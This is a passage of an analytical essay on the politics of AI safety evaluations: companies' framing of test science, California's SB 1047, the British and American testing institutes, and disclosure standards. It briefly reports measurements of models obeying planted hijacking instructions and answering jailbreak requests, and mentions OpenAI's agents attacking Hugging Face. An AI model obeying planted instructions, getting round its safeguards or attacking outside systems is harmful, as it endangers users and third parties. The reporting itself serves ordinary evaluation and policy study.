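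The method works better for comparing documents that answer the same question. In 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecoms policy, asked the public how to make AI accountable. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) is mostly about the company's own system cards, its tests and the outside testers it selected. It does not discuss how people harmed by AI could obtain a remedy.

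Campaigners focused on the law. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, Garcia (2023) argued on behalf of a consumer group that accountability measures must be enforceable and under democratic control. In CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), the Center for AI and Digital Policy said such measures would have "no meaningful impact" without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

Although OpenAI framed testing in technical terms, it also supported regulation. In the same comment, it backed registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, which someone who read only the pages on testing would probably not have expected. It compared this approach with the licensing of drug manufacturing, banking and air travel.

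Analysts can reduce the selection problem by fixing a rule for choosing documents, reading them whole and having a second person classify them independently. Judging omissions is harder, because every short document omits most things and the analyst decides which omissions matter. Showing that a frame had an effect requires different evidence, such as a change in a bill that follows from the argument.

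### Rigorous enough for promises, too young for law

Yew and Judge build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that software can reduce the cost of obeying the law. File-sharing networks, for example, avoided copyright enforcement through their design. Wu contrasted avoiding a law with changing it, which companies mainly do by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that a company's safety techniques can also help to change the law, or head it off. For evaluations, they describe a loop:

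1. Companies present evaluations as rigorous. Anthropic's 2025 safety framework describes them as giving "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI's describes investment in "science-backed" tests.
2. That rigour supports voluntary commitments such as the safety frameworks themselves.
3. When governments consider binding rules, companies describe the same science as immature. Yew and Judge quote OpenAI telling the NTIA that evaluation practices were "nascent", and Anthropic advising California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".
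4. An immature science needs investment, so companies and governments pay for more research. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to fund the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers, and Meta has paid university staff to write new benchmarks.
5. The research makes evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for voluntary commitments.

Yew and Judge compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2007 financial crash, which had an incentive to rate banks well because the banks paid them. Research grants don't guarantee companies similarly favorable results, since a researcher may use the money to show that a popular test is useless.

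The documents only partly support the loop. The claims of rigour come from 2025 and the claims of immaturity from earlier, so the science may have improved in between. OpenAI was also describing tests it was investing in, so its description was partly a statement of hope. OpenAI comes closest to making both claims at once in its comment to the NTIA on models that anyone can download. Yew and Judge take the word "nascent" from that comment, which also calls OpenAI's Preparedness Framework "a science-based approach", but the two descriptions are compatible because a field can be both scientific and young.

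Yew and Judge present Anthropic's letter on California's SB 1047 as an argument for hands-off regulation, although Anthropic had concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and have them audited, and would have linked their legal liability to the quality of those protocols. In the letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) called AI safety "a nascent field". It gave this as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, but also as a reason to push companies to invest in safety science. Yew and Judge quote from both points, which appear in Anthropic's list of the bill's benefits.

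Another passage in the letter supports them better. Anthropic had earlier objected to a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, which would have issued prescriptive guidance backed by penalties even if no harm had occurred. It thought this "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology". Legislators then removed the division and narrowed the scope for enforcement before any harm occurred. Here the argument that the technology was immature came before a specific weakening of a bill, and frame analysis can't supply that kind of evidence.

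This still does not prove cause, because others were lobbying too. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, lobbied for exceptions for open-source models. Newsom vetoed the bill even though Anthropic thought the amended version was probably worth having.

### Whether immature science is a reason to wait

The companies were probably right that the science was immature. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey and the unsupported assumptions in the cyber safety case template suggest that it still is. Yew and Judge do not dispute this. They say they are studying what the techniques do for the companies beyond their protective purposes, and are not arguing that the techniques necessarily fail at those purposes.

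Some people who accepted that the science of AI safety was young still wanted the government to act. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability* (2023) described the mechanisms for accountability as "relatively nascent" and admitted that its proposals might not guarantee accountability, but it urged the government to move quickly. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are among the best-known researchers in AI, so they knew how young the science was.

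Deciding whether to wait is a value choice of the kind Rudner described, because knowing that the tests are unreliable doesn't show whether it is worse to act too early or too late. A legislature that acts early may impose useless tests and delay good products, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

One reason to trust a test in a voluntary policy but not in a law might be that a company can make exceptions to its own policy. The test's error rates are the same in both. Suppose it fails 70% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, it would fail 7 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and pass 3 dangerous ones. A company that can make exceptions might release the 9 safe models that failed, but it might also release the 7 dangerous ones.

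Companies reasonably respond that they can replace a bad test in weeks, while a legislature may take years. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a poor one against requiring companies to test at all, because a law can require a testing process and leave the details open. Anthropic itself made this point in 2024, when it recommended adaptable rules, including requiring a safety process without prescribing its content.

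Waiting for the science of evaluation to mature could also go on for as long as AI keeps improving, because models keep outgrowing the tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a timeframe. It told Newsom that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, and the two-year mark came in August 2026.

### The turn towards binding rules

By then, the largest developers were asking for laws. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before public release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). In September, it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also backed state bills that year.

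This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Yew and Judge's account, in which companies use the immaturity of the science to keep regulation voluntary. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 already fit that version poorly. The companies may have changed their minds because the tests had improved or the dangers had grown. They may also have preferred one national law to many state laws. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack could have influenced the September call but not the June proposal.

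OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would make evaluations compulsory, but regulators would not decide whether a company could deploy a model. The government would test the model, and the company would decide how to respond to the results. In 2023, OpenAI had suggested that developers might need a licence to create models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, and an authority that grants licences can normally refuse them. The 2026 proposal therefore called for less outside control over releases than OpenAI had suggested three years earlier.

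California's experience also fits this narrower version. After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for an "empirical, science-based" analysis of the most advanced models. The transparency law that followed, SB 53, "codifies these voluntary commitments", according to a California State Senate press release. The companies' promises thus supplied much of the law's content rather than preventing legislation. Yew and Judge could reply that this is an example of changing the law to suit a company. Supporters could answer that legislators took a practice that already worked and made it binding on competitors who had ignored it. Both could be true, and the developers' early start gave them influence over the law that nobody had voted to give them.

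The White House took a different approach in its 2026 executive order on advanced AI. According to SiliconANGLE, the order sets up a benchmarking process to assess models' cyber capabilities and "determine the threshold" at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Officials would use an evaluation to draw a line where they might otherwise have used a standard, which is close to what Abdu and Jacobs describe, but the authority would go to the government rather than to AI developers. OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked, "when do you hit the capability threshold?" and complained that companies could not tell how much scrutiny to expect from the National Security Agency.

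### Whether a real standard would be better

Abdu and Jacobs concede that industry has long had an outsized role in standards bodies, which is a problem for anyone who wants evaluations to become more like standards. Large companies have pushed for complicated standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet, and have influenced the research and the membership of committees. Around the 1980s, groups of private firms also began to write standards among themselves because it was quicker than consulting everyone else. An AI standard from such a group would still be called a standard, but it could leave out the people at risk.

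Abdu and Jacobs therefore doubt that turning evaluations into standards would solve the problem, and worry that it could give weak tests more authority than they deserve. They want policymakers to agree on standards before choosing the tests, with the public represented in both decisions. They do not specify who would represent the public, or what should happen if those representatives want a stricter limit than the technical experts do.

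The value choices here are what to test, what score is good enough and whether to legislate before the science has matured. People disclose these choices unevenly. The ARC Prize Foundation openly stated its national loyalties, and Amodei acknowledged that strict tests might slow the industry. But a score reported alone doesn't show the limit it would have to meet, and people can use the argument that the science is too young to conceal a preference for one kind of mistake over another.

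Outsiders could challenge these choices most easily during public policy debates, such as the NTIA's open request for comments and the fight over SB 1047. They have much less chance once officials or companies have built a choice into a test. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* warns that the executive order classifies benchmarking and sets no criteria for choosing its "trusted partners". It recommends that federally funded research centres check the evaluation standards and that NIST publish selection criteria. The centres might catch technical errors, and published criteria would let people dispute the choice of partners, but neither would give the public a say in where the threshold lies.

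## Government testing institutes and the line between testing and deciding

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. This is roughly the division of labour Jeffrey wanted, in which scientists report what they find and other people decide what to do. But someone has to choose what the scientists test, and in both countries that choice has changed with the government's priorities.

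### Testing without regulating

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government set up in 2023 to bring AI researchers into the civil service. It became the AI Safety Institute that November. In its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hoped to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the "scientific and empirical". The institute would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

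Donelan's aim made sense for many of the questions people were asking in 2023. For example, experiments could replace much of the guesswork about whether a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen. But experiments could not answer the philosophical questions about how much danger to tolerate and for whose benefit.

At about the same time, the United States created its own AI Safety Institute at NIST, after an executive order from President Joe Biden. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the institute's staff.

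Testers can still have influence without formal powers. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American one's funding and more than three times its staff, and that its work contributes to other regulators' rules. In 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none that the American one had found. If a company fixes such a flaw, the testers have made the release safer without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

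### What the new names changed

When the British government launched its institute, it promised to examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025, Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on threats such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its daily work may not have. But the government had withdrawn its promise to examine bias without citing any evidence that biased systems had become less harmful.

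The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission had survived under the new name.

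In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now, so this renaming did not alter the centre's scope.

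NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties. Its national security evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus favours harms that testers can reproduce in a laboratory over slow or diffuse ones, although "demonstrable" sounds like a scientific standard. The centre must also compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for foreign influence in the latter. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is advocacy, so the same small staff is responsible for both advocacy and testing.

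The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Governments that disagree about what is safe can still agree on measurement methods, so the new name may help them cooperate, but it also makes the purpose of the measurements less clear.

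### The evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI published its best-known evaluation in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results from 19 benchmarks:

| What CAISI measured | Result |
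|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1 |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 |
| Hijacking, in which planted instructions divert an AI agent from its task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to obey than American frontier models |
| Jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get round a model's safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
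| Inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many as American models |

Other researchers with the same models, prompts and settings could check most of the performance and security results. According to NIST, when CAISI evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4, it checked its own set-up for errors by first reproducing a score that DeepSeek had reported. The jailbreaking gap is too large for minor differences in method to explain. Some of the gap may come from extra filters that American companies run on their own servers, but customers who use those servers also benefit from the filters.

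The choice of American models had a large effect on the comparison of capabilities. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and run them independently. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss offers this. CAISI later published a table of scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which includes the following:

| Benchmark | Best American score | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
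| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

V3.1 scored below the best American model on all eight benchmarks in the full table but beat gpt-oss on six, losing only on hacking. The comparison with gpt-oss matters to a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers and so cannot use GPT-5 over the internet. It is not a fair contest between the two companies' engineers, because gpt-oss is a much smaller model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates", which is a fair description only for customers who can use the best American models.

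### Measuring agreement with a government

CAISI's test of political narratives involved more value choices. It had 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The idea for such a test came from the White House. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluating how closely Chinese models aligned with state narratives.

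V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. These rates are less dramatic than the headline figure of four times as many narratives suggests, since an English-speaking user would get such an answer from V3.1 about twice as often as from an American model.

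These rates also depend on which talking points the testers include. Suppose a model agrees with 5 of 50 talking points and so scores 10%. If the testers add 50 more and the model rejects them all, its score falls to 5% although the model has not changed. CAISI used a larger set of questions in its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, and warned that the scores were not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

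Some claims by the Chinese government are plainly false, and a tester can mark them as such without taking sides, as with claims about whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989. Claims about whether Taiwan should be part of China are harder to mark, because that is not a question of fact. The test was also one-sided, because CAISI did not report how often any of the models repeated misleading claims by the American government. A government worried about Chinese influence has good reason to test for Chinese propaganda first, but this kind of test can't show that American models are politically neutral.

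*Do language models favor their home countries?*, a peer-reviewed study in a Harvard journal, is more even-handed than CAISI's test. It compares how four leading models rate world leaders. DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly, a result that CAISI's test could not have produced.

CAISI drew more modest conclusions than the politicians in charge of it. It cautioned that its results were preliminary and that including a model did not mean recommending it, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates*. But Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one foreign company, DeepSeek, so its results didn't apply to French or Canadian models. Even for DeepSeek, whether the danger outweighs the benefit of a free model depends on what someone uses it for.

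### A government's definition of neutrality

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on the day he published the AI Action Plan. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, models must not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

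The order treats unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of this dogma, but researchers also study both. If an official asks a model why one group of applicants gets fewer interviews, an answer that mentions unconscious bias could be a partisan slogan or an accurate summary of some experiments. An evaluator needs a view of what a neutral answer looks like to judge which it is, and the order has partly supplied one.

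Governments can decide what to buy, and the order is open about its political targets. It also lets companies meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and evaluations, which would help outsiders. But together with the DeepSeek evaluation, it made American policy on bias uneven. The government treated agreement with Beijing as a security risk and commitment to diversity as a product defect, but set no comparable test for agreement with the White House. A good "neutrality" score reported to a federal agency would measure how well a company's model fits that policy.

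### Why testers might stay out of politics

Political interference of this kind is one of the best reasons to keep testing separate from politics. People who disagree about how much risk to accept can still bargain if they trust the same measurements. The two boards in the invented release decision both accepted the 5% estimate, so they at least knew what they disagreed about. If each had hired its own partisan testers, they would have had to argue about the estimate too. In 1987, countries with very different economic interests agreed to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and solid evidence of the damage made agreement easier.

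Partisanship could also destroy support for safety measures. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that American policy on an issue tends to change little while a small group of specialists handles it, and can change abruptly once it becomes a wider political fight. Before the late 1970s, Americans mostly discussed gun control as a matter of crime and public safety. In 1977, activists took over the National Rifle Association and made the right to bear arms its main cause, and positions on gun laws gradually became a test of party loyalty. If opposition to AI safety became part of one party's identity, that party could abolish the testing institutes whenever it won power. Some AI safety advocates therefore recommend presenting AI safety as a technical problem.

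Testers who campaign also risk losing the trust that makes their results useful. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that some of the same funders pay for groups that run evaluations and for groups that lobby to make evaluations compulsory. Opponents can then accuse the lobbyists of trying to create business for their allies. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety researcher, was involved in both drafting California's SB 1047 and Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had arguably already reduced support for the bill. Leicht wants evaluators to concentrate on testing well, while government institutes and civil society groups with no stake in the evaluation business decide when to commission tests.

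The *International AI Safety Report* shows that a large group of experts can keep to this kind of restraint. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 30 governments nominate advisers, and it assesses the evidence without recommending policies. Bengio supported SB 1047 in a public letter under his own name, so a government that opposed the bill could use the report without endorsing his politics. The first full edition, in 2025, covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as weapons and loss of control. This range left readers freer to decide which risks mattered most than either institute's current list does.

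Leicht's own proposals show how hard it is to keep testing separate from deciding. He worries that developers keep publishing alarming results and then releasing the model anyway, which teaches everyone to ignore evaluations. If the model then does no obvious harm, sceptics can use that to dismiss later warnings. He therefore wants evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". He acknowledges that this requires judgements about values, and suggests that someone other than the evaluators could make them. That would preserve the separation, but whoever made those judgements would still need a limit on acceptable risk.

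### Why choosing the tests is already political

Critics of separating testing from deciding argue that choosing what to test already means ranking harms. An institute that assigns all ten of its testers to cyberattacks has in effect decided that a tenth tester on cyberattacks is worth more than a first on discrimination. That decision may be right, but the institute cannot establish this from its test results.

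Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger raised this objection before the British institute opened. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, they criticised the government's taskforce for relying so heavily on technical experts. The government planned to focus on the most advanced models and leave out "low risk" systems, and Vallor and Luger asked for whom the risk was low. They also gave examples of narrow expertise going wrong. Engineers designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women then died in crashes at higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, failed to detect dangerously low levels in some darker-skinned patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

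These examples are a stronger argument for including a wider range of expertise in testing than for putting testing under political control. A dummy shaped like a woman makes a crash test more accurate whatever one's politics. But somebody first had to think that women's injuries were worth a separate test, and the people most likely to notice the omission were not involved in designing the tests.

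*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) shows that the word "safe" can conceal a disagreement. The Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* counted discrimination as a safety problem, while SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could be safe by either definition and unsafe by the other. Wang describes safety as a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different aims to work together on it. That looseness is useful in a negotiation, but a testing institute has to choose particular tests, which will leave out some groups' concerns. Britain, for example, publicly excluded bias from its institute's focus.

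Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology doubts that testing the most advanced models can make them safe. In AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he argues that harm comes from how people and organisations use a model, so a certificate for the model alone would mislead. He compares AI testing with testing at the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until they got a negative result, and nine people died. Dobbe wants regulators to apply established methods from nuclear power and aviation, and he wants a more inclusive group to negotiate which risks are acceptable.

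Dobbe's conclusion is too sweeping. The peanut company cheated on its own tests, which is an argument for independent testing. Model tests also showed that a common jailbreak could get past DeepSeek's safeguards, which is useful to know however people use the model. But he is right that such results reveal little about what will happen in a particular hospital or bank, and that a government seal of approval could make people forget this.

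Supporters of separating testing from deciding want measurements that nobody has distorted to suit a party, while critics want a say in what gets measured. An institute could satisfy both groups if it let outsiders debate which tests to use and then let its staff run them without interference. The American centre has recently moved away from both practices.

### Results the public cannot see

The executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed in June 2026 also asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing internally. But its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so there may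 have been exceptions.

Officials have a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since a full account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, but they have withheld far more than that. The voluntary framework for the new tests is confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. A nonprofit sued for documents about the framework, and the administration declined to release key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

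Meanwhile, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the outcome. This looks like an extreme version of having scientists test the models and politicians decide what to do about them. But Jeffrey's scheme works only if the people deciding use the scientists' estimate. The public had no access to the evidence or the reasoning, so it couldn't tell whether the decisions were about danger, commerce or the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

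La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, describes a further loss of independence. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some observers thought this might bring the centre more money and attention, while critics feared officials would change or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said the administration was presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. This reverses Flinders and Buller's institutional depoliticisation, since politicians took control from the experts, yet the decision became even harder for the public to argue about.

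Both governments have been fairly open about some of their value choices. Britain announced that it would not focus on bias, and the Action Plan called for tests for Chinese propaganda. They have been less open about why they put certain harms first, and the United States has kept secret the standard a model must meet. British and American voters can complain to their representatives about this, whereas most people have no similar way to challenge a company's safety framework. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, but the reports had not resumed by November.

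Outsiders can take part more directly in questions of method. In late November, the centre published a draft on how to measure the extra help that AI gives people, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comments on it. A biologist could comment that an experiment is badly designed. But someone who wants to argue about how much extra help is too much would first need to know the government's limit, if it has one, and the testing framework that might contain it is still confidential.

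## Ways to let outsiders see and challenge the choices

Reformers have proposed several ways to let people outside the deciding body do more than comment on testing methods. Outsiders might see the choice, check the evidence, have a right to object and get an answer, or take part in the decision. Most proposals start with disclosure, because people can hardly object to a choice they don't know about.

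### Why disclosure is not enough

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, criticise the belief that anyone who can look inside a system can understand it and hold it to account. They list ten limits of transparency. For example, a company can release so much material that readers miss what matters, and readers may lack the training to interpret what they see. A system may also change so quickly that descriptions of it soon go out of date. If nobody has the power to act on a disclosure, it may only make people more cynical.

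AI safety documents have all of these problems. Anthropic's August Risk Report is too long for most readers, and a system card describes a model that its developer may replace within months.

A reader who fully understands a safety report may still have no way to refuse the system it describes. An early version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) gives the example of Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. Waymo regularly published safety reports, but more detailed ones would not have answered the residents of Phoenix who complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test".

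Disclosure still gives critics details they can challenge. METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey because it knew the questions, and if developers had to list every change to their safety frameworks, critics would know which changes to examine.

### A standard for reporting tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should report about their tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, and they refined it with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

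| Subject | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would suggest or rule it out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the grading was |
| Effort to bring out the model's abilities | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools used |
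| Results | 3 | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | How well people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely improvements, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

A developer gets one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. McCaslin and colleagues think a report must fully meet every criterion to give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests.

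Some of the criteria cover information closely related to the value choices. For full credit, a developer must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability and state whether it chose them before running the test. It must also describe the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. In one sample answer, an imaginary developer would have raised its risk rating if the results had met at least three of five conditions. One condition was that the model improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

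Registering that number in advance stops the developer from quietly changing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't explain why the number is 30. Suppose 40% of novices can complete a laboratory task without help. A model would meet the condition if it raised this to 70%, but not if it raised it to 69%. Someone who worried more about missing a danger than about a false alarm would choose a lower number. STREAM calls for a brief justification of the scores that matter on each test, such as a comparison with human experts, but the developer does not have to identify who would bear the risk or explain which benefits make it worth taking.

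The criterion on disagreements may reveal more. In its sample answer, three of the eight members of a safety team disagree with the official interpretation, and one of them wants a higher risk rating as a precaution. A reader would learn that people who had seen the same evidence weighed the possible mistakes differently.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could meet the standard with a badly flawed risk assessment, as long as outsiders could see the flaws.

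Other formats have a similar gap. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that brings published results together in one format, leaves out whether a score is good enough for safety or regulation, because the criteria vary by jurisdiction and use. The older Model Card format, from 2019, had a place for ethical considerations, but *EvalCards* (2025) criticises it for lacking a dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments. A developer could fully complete a STREAM report or an Evaluation Card without stating how much risk it had decided to tolerate.

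### What three reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to three spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invited the companies to dispute their judgements. The reports came out before STREAM, so the results reflect the companies' existing reporting habits rather than how well they followed the standard.

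Some of STREAM's criteria are alternatives (graders may be human or automated, for example), which left 23 to compare. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met. No report met the other seven. The results for individual tests were worse. For any one test, Google DeepMind's report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, and Anthropic's no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

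Missing details can change what a result seems to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that the newer model was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creator, SecureBio, required both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the report came out, so this is not evidence of concealment. Still, readers could not tell how much the format mattered.

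Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took the harder version of that test. Even so, a reader who learns that Gemini beat experts might ask what the company plans to do about it, while an improvement over earlier models sounds like ordinary progress.

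None of the reports specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher rating. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but suggest that a company publish in advance the kinds of results that would worry it, while remaining free to revise the list. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so newer ones may do better.

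### Evaluators inside the company

Readers of a report can check only what the developer has put in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that companies must slow down improvements in AI so that safety work can keep up. As part of this plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

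These evaluators would have about the same access as an employee. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they should be able to assess whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* adds that they would have access to internal tools and risk-assessment processes. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promising that "we will do the same".

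Embedding evaluators would be an improvement on having them review a finished report. METR learned of the missing answer in Anthropic's survey from private correspondence, but an embedded evaluator might have read the answers as they came in. Evaluators present during training could also notice problems with models the company has not released.

The evaluators' independence would depend on the conditions of their appointment. The company installs them, and if it also pays them, they may hesitate to embarrass it. Prothom Alo points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes a damaging report cost them more. Fixed terms of office, money from a shared fund and a right to publish without the company's approval would make the evaluators harder to silence.

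The tasks described for these evaluators concern compliance and evidence. An evaluator who found that Anthropic had followed its policy would have no breach to report, even if the policy itself accepted too much risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standards that Anthropic wants its rivals to copy "woefully inadequate", a more basic complaint that better access would not settle.

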